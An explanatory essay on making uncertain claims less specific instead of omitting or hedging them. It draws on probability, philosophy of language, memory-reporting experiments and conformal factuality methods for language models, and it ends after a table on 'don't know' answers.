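# Making Uncertain Claims Less Specific Instead of Leaving Them Out

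## What it means to make a claim coarser

Coarsening a claim, or backing off from it, means replacing it with a less specific claim that the original entails. For example, "on 22 March 1958" becomes "in 1958", and "in Westcliff-on-Sea" becomes "in Essex". People often do this when they know only part of an answer. Psychologists and philosophers of language have studied the practice for decades. Researchers on language models, the systems behind chatbots, began studying it more recently because models' answers are often broadly right but wrong in the details.

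A much-used example comes from *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024). In December 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. A model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question, and researchers call each answer a sample. The samples here included "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so all three have the wrong day and month but the right year. Anyone who got one of these answers got a false date, although the samples together pointed to the correct year.

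Someone who doubts the claim "Bils was born on March 22, 1958" can assert it anyway, assert it with the doubt stated ("probably March 22, 1958"), make it coarser ("1958"), or omit it. For a question with a single answer, omitting the claim amounts to saying "I don't know".

In a longer text, a writer can decide separately for each claim whether to delete it or make it less specific. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which combines a nationality, a profession and a date. Researchers split such sentences into atomic claims, short self-contained statements of a single fact. A writer who is unsure only of the day can keep the nationality and profession, and either delete the date of birth or reduce it to "born in July 1897".

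Yona and colleagues observe that people give less specific answers when they know less, without being told to. A father who is asked for his son's date of birth gives the full date. If he is asked about a celebrity, he might give a year or a decade, and if he is asked about a stranger, he says he doesn't know.

### Why the coarser claim is at least as likely to be true

One claim entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false. If A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A:

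P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

If B is a coarser version of claim A, every situation that makes A true also makes B true. B may also be true in some situations where A is false, so B is at least as probable as A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the extension rule and regard it as the most basic qualitative law of probability. In their example, the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. The rule holds for any assignment of probabilities, so even two people who disagree completely about Bils's birthday must each, if they are consistent, give the year at least as much probability as the day.

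Suppose a speaker has the following (invented) probabilities in mind.

| Claim about Bils's birth | Probability | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| on 22 March 1958 | 0.10 | – |
| in March 1958 | 0.14 | 0.04 for the other days of March |
| in 1958 | 0.80 | 0.66 for the other eleven months |
| in the 1950s | 0.96 | 0.16 for the other nine years |
| at some time or other | 1.00 | 0.04 for everything else |

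The probabilities can't fall as the claim gets coarser, but they rise unevenly. Going from the day to the month adds almost nothing for this speaker, because she has no idea of the month either. Going from the month to the year adds 66 points. Going from the year to the decade adds only 16 more, because there is little room left to rise.

The rule compares two claims but does not guarantee that either is true. Had Bils been born in 1961, the day, month, year and decade in the table would all have been false. The rule also applies only when the specific claim entails the coarser one. "On 22 March 1958" entails "in the late 1950s" but not "in the mid-1950s", which could be false even if the original were true. In a negative sentence, the broader date is the riskier one, because "Bils was not born in the 1950s" is a stronger claim than "Bils was not born in 1958".

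The rule applies to probabilities, but people's hunches may not follow it. Tversky and Kahneman point out that an added detail can make a description feel more likely, because the fuller version fits a familiar type better or comes to mind more easily. A person, or a model asked to rate its own claims, could therefore give a specific day a higher probability than the year containing it. A method that relies on such inconsistent ratings will be inconsistent too.

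### The price, and where the ladder ends

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) use an idea from philosophical logic that makes it easy to see what information is lost when a claim is made coarser. A claim picks out a set of possible worlds, or ways the world might be, and whoever asserts it is committed to the real world being in that set. "On 22 March 1958" picks out a small set, "in 1958" a larger one that contains it, and "in the 1950s" a larger one still. A speaker who abstains is in effect committed only to the set of all possible worlds, which excludes nothing.

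A specificity ladder is a series of versions of one claim, ordered from the most to the least specific. The last rung is to omit the claim, which makes omission the extreme case of coarsening.

A larger set is more likely to contain the truth, but it rules out less. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap built a theory of information on this tradeoff in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014), the theory's central principle is that the likelier a proposition is to be true, the less information it carries. One of their measures of a sentence's content is 1 − p, where p is the sentence's probability before any investigation.

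Someone who knows only that Bils was born in the twentieth century, and considers all 36,525 days equally likely, would give "in the 1950s" a probability of about 0.10, so its content is about 0.90. "In 1958" has a content of 0.99, and the full date about 0.99997. "In the twentieth century" has a probability of 1 and a content of zero because she already knew it. These probabilities, from before she hears the answer, determine how much a claim would narrow the possibilities. The table above gives the speaker's probabilities, which measure how safe each claim is to make. Coarsening a claim raises both probabilities, so the claim becomes safer but less informative.

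The coarsest possible claim is true of anyone, such as "Bils was born on some date". Such a claim is vacuous because the asker learns nothing from it that the question did not already imply. Yona and colleagues' test for this is to blank out the name in the question and see whether a person could still produce the answer. "Earth" is a vacuous answer to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" because it also answers "Where was [X] born?". Goren and colleagues give "X is a person" as their example of a claim with no information. Whether a claim is vacuous depends on the question and on what the asker already knows. "Born in the twentieth century" is an empty answer about a professor at work today, but it could be informative about a skeleton in an unmarked grave.

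Even well before that limit, a coarser claim can be true but less useful than a precise false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer for an event that exactly 200 guests will attend. "There will be 201" is false and "There will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the false claim would be much more useful to a caterer ordering food. The probability argument doesn't account for how close a false claim is to the truth, which affects how much harm it does.

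In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice holds that cooperative speakers try to be as informative as the exchange requires and to avoid asserting what they lack adequate evidence for. He notes that these two demands can clash. Someone who is asked for a birthday but knows only the year cannot satisfy both.

### Ladders of different kinds

Dates are easy to make coarser because each day belongs to exactly one month, year, decade and century, and these can be read off the date itself. Places also have natural levels, such as city, region, country and continent, but their names don't show what those levels are. One has to know that Westcliff-on-Sea is in Essex. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) rely on these fixed hierarchies and note that other kinds of answer lack them.

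Coarsening a date from day to month, year, decade or century can make it much vaguer than necessary. If a speaker is unsure whether an event happened on 31 December 1959 or 2 January 1960, the first of these levels that covers both dates is the century, because they fall in different months, years and decades. "Around New Year 1960" would be far more useful, but it isn't one of the standard levels.

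People have no standard ladder of coarser descriptions. Yona and colleagues ask who translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English, and they coarsen their answer, Michael Madhusudan Dutta, to "an Indian poet". That can be coarsened further to "a poet", which drops the nationality, or to "an Indian", which drops the profession, and neither of these entails the other. "A dramatist" is also true of Dutta, but it is not an intermediate step between any of these answers. "A translator" follows from the name too, but it is vacuous as an answer because the question already supplies it. Yona and colleagues add that many true properties of a person, such as Dutta's shoe size, would be pointless as answers to a factual question. Entailment determines which coarser claims are safe, but someone still has to judge which are worth making.

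A claim about a cause can also be made coarser in more than one way. "He died of bacterial pneumonia" can become "he died of a bacterial infection" or "he died of a lung disease", and the better choice depends on whether the speaker is unsure about the organ or the germ. Speakers can choose their own boundaries for numbers. An attendance of 4,217 supports "more than 4,000", "fewer than 5,000" and "between 4,200 and 4,300", and neither of the first two claims implies the other.

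Philosophers call one term a specifier of another when it entails the other but the other does not entail it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, several different relations fit that description. A speaker can drop part of a conjunction, going from "an Indian poet" to "a poet". She can describe the same property less exactly, going from scarlet to red to coloured. Or she can widen the claim to "this or that", for instance "1958 or 1961". Some properties vary along several dimensions. A colour has a hue, a brightness and a saturation, and a witness may be sure of one and vague about the others.

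Sometimes dropping part of a claim is enough to make it coarser. In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, which was wrong by almost two decades. Goren and colleagues point out that removing "very first" makes the sentence true.

In general, then, a claim and its coarser versions form a branching graph. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the answers a model gives to a question. It merges answers that imply each other and draws an arrow from each specific answer to every more general one it implies, as from "in the 1920s" to "in the early 20th century". Answers that exclude one another, such as 1920, 1926 and 1929, can all have arrows leading to the same decade, just as the three dates for Bils all lead to 1958. A specificity ladder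 is one path through such a graph. Where there are several paths, whoever builds the ladder chooses which part of the answer to give up first.

### Coarsening and hedging

"Probably in 1958" and "in the 1950s" both sound more careful than "in 1958", but they make different claims. If Bils had turned out to be born in 1957, "in the 1950s" would still have been true. A speaker who said "probably in 1958" would have given the wrong year, though they would have made clear that they were unsure.

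van Elswyk, in *Hedging in discourse*, analyses the difference with a houseplant. Asked which plant wilted, one person answers "the monstera wilted" and another "probably the monstera wilted". Both have given the same answer. On van Elswyk's account a plain statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true, and the hedge cancels that signal while leaving the answer as it was. There is an exception, for questions that are themselves about probability. If someone asks which plant has probably wilted, the word "probably" belongs to the answer and no longer softens it. Some small words also look like hedges and behave like coarsening: "around 1958" covers more years than "1958" does.

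Hedges and coarser claims convey different information. Ellinger and Groh remark that "probably March 10, 1879", as a birth date for Einstein, doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. "In 1879" shows that the speaker's knowledge stops at the year, but not how sure she is of it. A percentage might show that, though Jiang and colleagues warn that "an 80% chance" from a model may express the model's confidence rather than how often such answers are right. A speaker can also combine a hedge with a coarser claim, as in "certainly the 1950s, probably 1958".

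### Four terms for measuring the trade

Confidence is a speaker's or model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a claim is true. It can be high even when the claim is false, and Ellinger and Groh stress that a model may confidently repeat the same mistake across samples. The threshold is the lowest confidence at which a claim may be stated. With the invented probabilities above, the speaker can give the year if the threshold is 0.75, but must give the decade instead if it is 0.9. Risk is the share of stated claims that are wrong or unsupported. Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains after editing. Raising the threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage, and a speaker who states nothing makes no errors but has zero coverage.

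## The case for coarsening, and two rules for choosing the level

Supporters of coarsening think that "know" and "don't know" are too crude as categories. Someone who has forgotten the date of a friend's wedding often still remembers the season or the year. If her only options are to give the date or stay silent, she has to either guess or withhold something true that the asker could have used.

*Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky, 2005) reviews experiments in which people lost the exact wording of a text within about four days but lost its meaning more slowly. Students remember the concepts of a course longer than its specific facts, and readers remember what a character did in a story after they have forgotten the character's name. The paper concludes that forgetting can be partial. How much a person remembers depends on how much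 detail the question requires, so no single curve can describe forgetting.

People make their claims coarser when they are free to. In a 1996 study by the psychologist Ronald Fisher, viewers of a filmed robbery made as many statements about it 40 days later as they had soon afterwards, and about 90% were correct both times. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, explain that this was possible because the later statements were coarser. If the viewers had been required to give the original level of detail or say nothing, they would have made more mistakes or said less.

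Supporters of coarsening disagree about how much detail to give up. Some favour a confidence threshold, where the speaker gives the most specific answer that meets it. Others favour a trade-off, where she weighs an answer's chance of being true against how informative it is, and accepts some risk of error for more precision.

### The confidence bar

Suppose a lawyer asks a witness when an accident happened. In Goldsmith and colleagues' account, the witness considers an answer to the nearest minute, then to the nearest five minutes, then ten, and gives the first one she is, say, 90% sure of. They call this satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. How much safer a coarser answer would be doesn't affect her choice. In the rival theory they tested, she takes that into account by multiplying each answer's chance of being right by its worth and giving the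 answer with the highest product.

Forty students at the University of Haifa answered 40 questions about quantities and dates, each at two levels of detail. For example, they gave a two-year range and a ten-year range for when the Berlin Wall fell. The wide ranges were on average five times as wide as the narrow answers. The students then imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and picked one of their two answers to each question.

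They picked the narrow answer 41% of the time. The answers they picked were right 59% of the time, compared with 32% for all the narrow answers and 75% for all the wide ones, so they were pursuing neither accuracy alone nor precision alone. They also had some idea of which details to trust, since the narrow answers they gave were right 50% of the time, compared with 21% for those they held back.

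In a second experiment, 32 other students also estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their confidence in the narrow answer alone predicted 81% of their choices, and adding their confidence in the wide answer did not significantly improve the predictions. More confidence in the wide answer slightly reduced the chance that they chose it, although it should have increased that chance if they were weighing the two answers against each other.

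The third experiment added payments for correct answers and a one-shekel penalty for wrong ones. A correct narrow answer paid five shekels on half of the questions and two on the rest, while a correct wide answer always paid one. Students gave the narrow answer to 29% of the five-shekel questions and 19% of the two-shekel questions. Goldsmith and colleagues then estimated the minimum confidence for giving the narrow answer that best fitted each student's choices. This threshold averaged 0.58 on five-shekel questions and 0.74 on two-shekel questions, and the fitted thresholds reproduced about 90% of the choices. A rule based on the ratio between students' confidence in the narrow and wide answers reproduced 76%.

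This is good evidence that people use a bar, but it doesn't show that they should. When the payoffs are known, we can calculate the best policy. On a five-shekel question, a narrow answer with probability p of being right earns 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1 shekels on average. A wide answer with probability q earns 2q − 1. The narrow answer pays better whenever p is more than a third of q. If a student gives her narrow answer a probability of 0.5 and her wide one 0.6, she should choose the narrow one, which earns 2 shekels on average instead of 0.2. But if she uses a bar of 0.58, she will choose the wide one, because only that answer clears it.

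Even so, the students did fairly well. They earned 14.6 shekels on average, compared with 9.3 for always giving the wide answer and 3.5 for always giving the narrow one. A bar is also easy to use, because the speaker only has to check one number.

That number has to be accurate, though, and the students' confidence was not. In the second experiment, when students said they were 100% certain, only 69% of their narrow answers and 81% of their wide ones were right. At any given level of stated confidence, the wide answers were right about 26 percentage points more often than the narrow ones. Someone who relies on such estimates and requires 90% confidence will be wrong more than 10% of the time and will give narrow answers too often.

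### What happens as memory fades

In principle, a person with a fixed bar could stay equally accurate as her memory fades by giving coarser answers. Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky tested this in 2005. Seventy-two students read a fictitious police interview about a pub argument that led to an assault. They answered questions about 22 numerical details in the same session, a day later or a week later. For each detail, such as the victim's weight, they gave an exact figure and a range, which for weight was ten kilograms wide. They then chose which to give an investigator.

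| | Same session | One day later | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures that were right | 58% | 30% | 21% |
| Ranges that were right | 76% | 58% | 50% |
| Share of questions on which students chose the range | 43% | 61% | 75% |
| Chosen answers that were right | 71% | 49% | 45% |

After a week, the ranges were right more than twice as often as the exact figures. Some of that difference is luck, since a range is easier to hit by guessing, but much of it comes from partial knowledge that would have been lost by leaving the claims out.

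The students chose ranges more often as time passed, but the accuracy of their chosen answers still fell from 71% to 49% in a day, then held roughly steady. The bar that best fitted their choices hardly moved (0.80, 0.76 and 0.83), but their confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 12 points in the first session and 25 points a day later. An answer that felt 80% certain was therefore less likely to be right than one that had felt 80% certain the day before. The students would have had to raise their bar to stay as accurate.

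The experiment caused some of the fall, because even a student who always chose the range would have been right only 58% of the time after a day. So Goldsmith and colleagues let 48 other students choose their own widths. Wider correct answers earned less, and wrong answers cost one shekel on some questions and ten on others. Accuracy still fell from 76% to 58% in a day. Students gave wider answers when a mistake cost ten shekels, but they were right no more often than when it cost one.

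The students had not widened their answers enough. Suppose a student remembers that a man in the story drank six beers, doubts it, and says "between 5 and 7". If he drank four, her answer is less precise and still wrong. If she had said "I don't remember", she would have avoided the error. A speaker can omit a claim well knowing only that it may be wrong, but to coarsen it well, she also needs some idea of how far off it may be.

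The ten-shekel penalties changed how much detail the students gave, even though a penalty can't change what someone remembers. This also counts against the simpler explanation that people just report the finest detail they remember. Besides meeting their confidence bar, people want to give some minimum amount of information, and Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that they often go below the bar to do so.

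### Accepting some error in return for precision

The trade-off rule starts from how listeners judge a mistake. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) describe two men who both arrive for a meeting at 5:15. John had promised to come at "5:00 pm" and Bill at "fivish". John's lateness seems worse because he had promised a more exact time. Yaniv and Foster infer that people judge an error relative to the precision the speaker claimed.

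They turned this into a model in which accuracy and informativeness each contribute a term and the terms add up. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) they report that it fitted the way participants ranked estimates in three studies. One can write it as a penalty, where lower is better:

penalty = |t − m| / g + α ln g

Here t is the true value, m is the speaker's best single estimate (or the midpoint of her range if she gives none), and g is the width of the range. The first term is her error divided by that width. The second is the natural logarithm of the width, one of several ways to measure lost information. With a logarithm, widening a range from 10 to 20 adds the same penalty as widening it from 100 to 200. The weight α represents how much the listener minds imprecision. Widening a range shrinks the first term and raises the second.

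In the best-known test, which Yaniv and Foster (1997) recall in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, respondents saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They then learned that the true number was 159 and said which estimate was better. About 90% preferred "140–150", although only the wider range contains the true number.

The formula can match that judgment. The midpoint of "140–150" is 145, which is off by 14, or 1.4 times the range's width. The midpoint of "50–300" is 175, which is off by 16, or 0.064 times the range's width. The natural logarithms of the widths are 2.30 and 5.52. The narrow range therefore has the lower penalty whenever α is above about 0.42.

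The example is weaker support for the rule than it appears from the 90% figure. The respondents already knew the answer when they judged, so the false range, "140–150", could not mislead them, but it could mislead a listener who has to rely on it. The midpoints of the two ranges were also about equally far from the truth, so the wide range did not offer a better single estimate.

Yaniv and Foster (1997) studied speakers instead of listeners. Forty-four University of Chicago students answered 42 questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing a scale for each answer, such as centuries, decades or single years. They would have been right 5% of the time if they had always used the finest scale, and 67% if they had always used the second-coarsest. When they chose the scale themselves, they were right 37% to 56% of the time on every scale except the coarsest, which covered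 all the possibilities. They gave coarser answers when they knew less, but only until they had roughly an even chance of being right. Yaniv and Foster take this as a sign that people balance accuracy against informativeness. A rule requiring about 50% confidence would produce much the same pattern, so this result can't distinguish the two rules the way Goldsmith's experiments could.

Another 43 students were asked for ranges they were 95% sure of. Only 43% of these ranges contained the truth, and they were not significantly wider than the conversational answers. To be right 95% of the time, the typical student would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the US population becomes 80 to 380 million when made five times as wide, and at 17 times its lower end falls below zero. Yaniv and Foster suggest that such ranges are better read as a sign of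 how large an error to expect. A person who names a decade will probably be wrong by no more than a couple of decades, and very rarely by a century.

Overconfidence would also make ranges too narrow, but in an essay with Kevin Dorst, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern points to evidence that it is not the only cause. People who had given ten ranges at 90% confidence estimated that about six of the ten were right, so they knew they had taken risks. In another study, people's 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time. When people instead named a lower and an upper limit separately, which removes the reward for a narrow range, the figure was 57%. The wish to be informative seems to explain part of the shortfall, and overconfidence may explain the rest, since 57% is still well below 80%.

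### Good guesses

Yaniv and Foster's formula works for numbers but not for names. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, offer a trade-off for any question with a list of possible answers. In their example, Latif is choosing between four law schools. Based on earlier applicants with the same choice, the probabilities are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses about where he will go, but "Yale or Stanford" is an odd one.

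They give a guess the value

V = P × J^S

where P is the probability that the guess is true and S is the share of the possible answers that it rules out. J is a number of at least 1 that expresses how much the guesser cares about being specific. In effect, a true guess earns J^S points and a false one earns nothing, so V is the number of points she can expect. If J is 1, only truth counts and the best guess is "one of those four".

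For Latif, "Yale" is worth 0.38 × J^0.75, because it rules out three schools of the four. "Yale or Harvard" is worth 0.68 × J^0.5, and adding Stanford makes it 0.88 × J^0.25. Comparing these shows what each guesser should say:

| Value of J | Best guess |
|---|---|
| below about 1.7 | one of those four |
| about 1.7 to 2.8 | Yale, Harvard or Stanford |
| about 2.8 to 10 | Yale or Harvard |
| above about 10 | Yale |

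"Yale or Stanford" is never best, whatever J is, because "Yale or Harvard" rules out just as many schools and is more likely to be true.

Dorst and Mandelkern argue that a simple bar can't explain this pattern. If "Yale" is acceptable at 38%, the bar must be no higher than 38%, so "Yale or Stanford", at 58%, should be acceptable too. This is a good objection to a rule that allows any answer above the bar, but a weaker one to Goldsmith's rule, which selects the most specific answer above it. With a bar of 35%, only "Yale" qualifies. With a bar of 55%, "Yale or Harvard" and "Yale or Stanford" are both above it and equally specific, so the rule needs a tie-breaker, but choosing the likelier one would work.

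A guess that might be false can convey more of what a speaker believes than one that is certainly true. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, propose that a guess is a compressed summary of everything the speaker thinks likely. Suppose she gives Germany a 45% chance of winning the World Cup, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. "Any of them might win" is certainly true, but it suggests that she thinks their chances are about equal. "Germany or Italy" suggests that she thinks Italy is likelier to win than France. "Germany or France" gives a much better picture of her beliefs.

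To make this exact, they assume a listener takes each outcome the speaker mentions to be a fixed number of times as likely as each outcome she leaves out. The best guess is the one that brings the listener's probabilities closest to the speaker's. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows the more they differ.

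An urn holds five red balls, three green, three yellow and one blue. If listeners take each colour mentioned to be twice as likely as each of the others, the divergence is about 0.056 for "red", 0.065 for "red or green", 0.046 for "red, green or yellow" and 0.121 for all four colours. "Red or green" is worse than both "red" and the three-colour guess because it wrongly implies that there are more green balls than yellow. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula can't produce this ranking, because under it anyone who cares enough about being specific to prefer "red" to "red or green" must also prefer "red or green" to the three-colour guess.

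Quillien and colleagues had 64 people make their own guesses about 13 such urns. Ninety-eight percent of the guesses were efficient, meaning that no other guess was more specific without being less likely, or more likely without being less specific. With random guessing, 41% would have been efficient. For the five-three-three-one urn, guesses of one or three colours were more common than guesses of two, as the compression account predicts. Across all the urns, that account's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the share of people who made each guess, compared with 0.93 for the trade-off formula and 0.43 for a model in which people care only about being right.

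The results for individuals were less clear. The trade-off formula best described 27 of the 64 people, and the compression account best described 15. In an earlier experiment, where people rated guesses instead of making them, about half simply gave higher ratings to more probable guesses. Many people seem willing to accept a greater risk of being wrong in order to say something more specific, but not everyone is, and how the question is asked matters. The people who made their own guesses did so by completing the sentence "The ball drawn from the box will probably be", which marks the answer as a guess.

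### Where the rules give different answers

The two rules often agree, but not always. We can compare them using the speaker who is unsure when Mark Bils was born, with the invented probabilities from the previous section. She knows he was born in the twentieth century, so S is the share of the century's days that a claim rules out. The last column gives each claim's value on Dorst and Mandelkern's formula if J is 10.

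| Claim | Probability (P) | Share ruled out (S) | Value (P × 10^S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| on 22 March 1958 | 0.10 | 0.99997 | 1.00 |
| in March 1958 | 0.14 | 0.999 | 1.40 |
| in 1958 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 7.82 |
| in the 1950s | 0.96 | 0.90 | 7.63 |
| at some time in the century | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

She says "in the 1950s" if she uses a bar of 0.9, and "in 1958" if she uses the trade-off. The year is ten times as precise as the decade, but it has a 20% chance of being false, compared with 4% for the decade. If J were below about 7.6, she would give the decade under the trade-off too.

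The bar takes no account of how much detail is lost in meeting it. Suppose she is fairly sure that Bils was born in 1958, unless she has confused him with someone else, in which case she has no idea. She might then give the year a probability of 0.88 and the decade 0.89. Neither reaches 0.9, so she has to say "in the twentieth century" and lose nearly everything she knew, even though the year was only 0.02 short. The trade-off formula scores the year at 8.6 and the century at 1, so she would give the year.

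The trade-off has the opposite fault. On Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, saying nothing scores 1 and a very specific claim scores nearly J times its probability. If J is 10, almost any specific claim with more than a 10% chance of being true therefore scores higher than saying nothing. In the table, "in March 1958" scores higher than the empty answer even though it has an 86% chance of being false. By this formula, a speaker with only those two options should say "in March 1958", and a listener who took this for knowledge would probably form a false belief.

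Yaniv and Foster's formula can even favour a range that the speaker knows to be wrong, as Mandelkern notes in the essay with Dorst. Suppose a clerk reading a smudged digit is certain that a crowd numbered either 100 or 200, and let α be 1. The range "125–175" is sure to miss the truth, yet it has a lower penalty (4.9) than "100–200" (5.1), which is sure to contain it. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula avoids this because it gives no value to an answer that has no chance of being true.

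Supporters of the trade-off can reply that they are describing guesses, and that people who ask for a guess know what they are getting. That is a fair defence of "Yale" as a guess about Latif, but a weaker one of the plain statement "Bils was born in 1958", because on van Elswyk's account of hedging, a speaker who says this without a hedge signals that they know it.

A scoring formula could also subtract points for false answers, which earn zero in Dorst and Mandelkern's formula. If each false answer lost 1.2 points or more, the speaker in the table would switch from the year to the decade. That penalty is small compared with the 9.8 points she earns for a true answer of "1958". So whether the two rules disagree in a particular case can depend heavily on how bad one thinks it is to say something false.

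A bar requires only one choice, and its meaning is plain: if a speaker's confidence is accurate, at least 90% of the claims she makes with a bar of 0.9 will be true. J has no everyday meaning. Linnemann and Azhar (2024) write in *Better permissible guesses* that which guesses the account permits depends on how one weighs accuracy against specificity. The right weight also seems to vary from question to question. In one of the essay's examples, three candidates for mayor have chances of 45%, 35% and 20%, and naming the favourite beats naming the top two only once J reaches about 6. In another, the favourite has a 50% chance, a rival has 10%, and 40 others have 1% each. Naming the favourite seems at least as natural there, but J would have to be over 2,000. Someone who always set J at 10 would name one candidate in the first election and two in the second.

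## The case for omitting the claim or stating the doubt

A confidence bar and a trade-off are both ways of choosing which version of a doubtful claim to give, but some people would rather not give a weaker version at all. Some would omit the claim, because a weaker version could also be wrong and may tell the asker too little to be worth that risk. Others would keep the precise claim and say how doubtful it is, because a vaguer one leaves out the speaker's best guess.

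### Deleting doubtful claims

Making a claim less specific means writing a new claim, which can introduce a new mistake. A model trying to generalize "born in Westcliff-on-Sea" might write "born in Kent" instead of "born in Essex". Deletion carries much less of this risk, because everything left in the answer was there before. It also makes the answer easier to check, because someone who has judged each claim once knows which shortened versions are free of errors, while each less specific wording has to be judged separately.

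Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use deletion to limit how many answers contain an error. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model answers the question, then splits its answer into atomic claims.
2. The model scores each claim. In the most promising version, it answers the question five more times, and a claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it.
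3. A program deletes every claim that scores below a threshold.
4. The model joins the remaining claims into a new text.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, which consists of questions for which people have already checked every claim in the model's answers. Each of these answers has a lowest threshold that would have removed all its false claims. If there are nine answers and the aim is for at least 80% of new answers to contain no errors, the threshold to use is the eighth lowest of the nine.

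This works because a new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, though it is unknown. If the new question is of the same kind as the nine old ones, its threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten. In eight cases out of ten, it is no higher than the eighth-lowest old threshold, so using that old threshold removes every false claim. In general, with n checked answers and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold to use is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

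The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the scores are. But if the model repeats its false claims so often that they score highly, the threshold has to be higher, which removes more true claims along with the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the answer may be uninformative or even empty.

They tried the method on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and checked 50 of its answers by hand in each of three areas. Only about 25% of its short biographies were free of false claims. Deleting around half of the claims raised that to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. For maths problems, a similar gain required deleting about a tenth. The measure is strict, since a single false claim makes a whole biography count as wrong.

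The method Mohri and Hashimoto tested removes some claims from an answer and leaves the others unchanged, although they call it "back-off" and describe it as making answers less specific. They introduce the idea with a series of increasingly general answers to the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. Removing claims makes an answer less specific as a whole, but it doesn't make any individual claim more general. For example, GPT-4 wrote that the journalist Michael Valpy was born on July 30, 1942, in Toronto. The edited biography omits his birth entirely, and the method didn't try replacing these details with "in the 1940s" or "in Canada". It is harder to determine whether coarser claims like these could carry the same guarantee, because someone has to write and check them.

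Deletion can also introduce new wording, because the model rewrites the remaining claims as a text, and the guarantee depends on it adding nothing. True sentences can also mislead when the sentences around them are removed. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and included a note that it was unclear which one the question meant. The edited answer describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, so a reader who meant the football player isn't warned that the name is ambiguous.

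### Answers too coarse to be worth giving

A speaker can meet any standard of confidence by being vague enough. Someone with little idea how many countries there are in Africa could say "between 5 and 200" and be quite sure of being right. People don't usually talk like this. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) argues that people require an answer to be informative enough to be worth giving, as well as likely enough to be right. When someone knows very little, there may be no answer that meets both requirements.

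They tested this on 24 students at the University of Haifa with 40 questions about numbers and dates. Beforehand, three judges had looked at six possible answers to each question, from exact to extremely wide, and marked the point where the answers became unacceptably coarse. In a trial, people could usually answer 20 of the questions correctly without going past that point, but not the other 20. The students could give an exact figure or a range of any width. They were asked to be as helpful as possible to a friend who had asked the question, and to rate how likely each answer was to be right.

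If the students had followed only a minimum level of confidence, they would have widened their ranges on the hard questions until they reached it. Ackerman and Goldsmith estimated each student's minimum by finding the level of confidence at which answers suddenly became common. The average minimum was 69%. On the hard questions, 45% of the answers fell below the student's own minimum, compared with 27% on the easier ones. Another way of estimating the minimum gave 56% and 35%.

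Another 24 students answered without rating their confidence, and their ranges were about as wide and as often right as those of the students who gave ratings. So being able to admit doubt in the ratings probably doesn't explain why students felt free to be precise. To check that lack of knowledge mattered, rather than some other feature of the hard questions, Ackerman and Goldsmith gave 24 more students only hard questions, after showing them the answers to half of them in passing. The students' answers fell below the bar on 25% of the questions whose answers they had seen and on 45% of the rest.

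The paper suggests that this overstatement occurs because listeners notice at once when an answer is too vague to be useful, but may find out only much later, if ever, that an answer was false.

In the last experiment, 24 students could also say "don't know". They did so on 45% of the hard questions and 30% of the easier ones, even though they could have given as wide a range as they liked. The share of answers below the bar fell to 20% on hard questions and 15% on easier ones. On this account, a speaker who says "I don't know" may know something, but has no answer that is both safe enough and informative enough.

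"Don't know" did less for accuracy than one might expect. Multiplying the reported averages gives roughly these results for every 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions, had to answer | 37 | 63 | – |
| Hard questions, could say "don't know" | 21 | 34 | 45 |
| Easier questions, had to answer | 63 | 37 | – |
| Easier questions, could say "don't know" | 46 | 24 | 30 |

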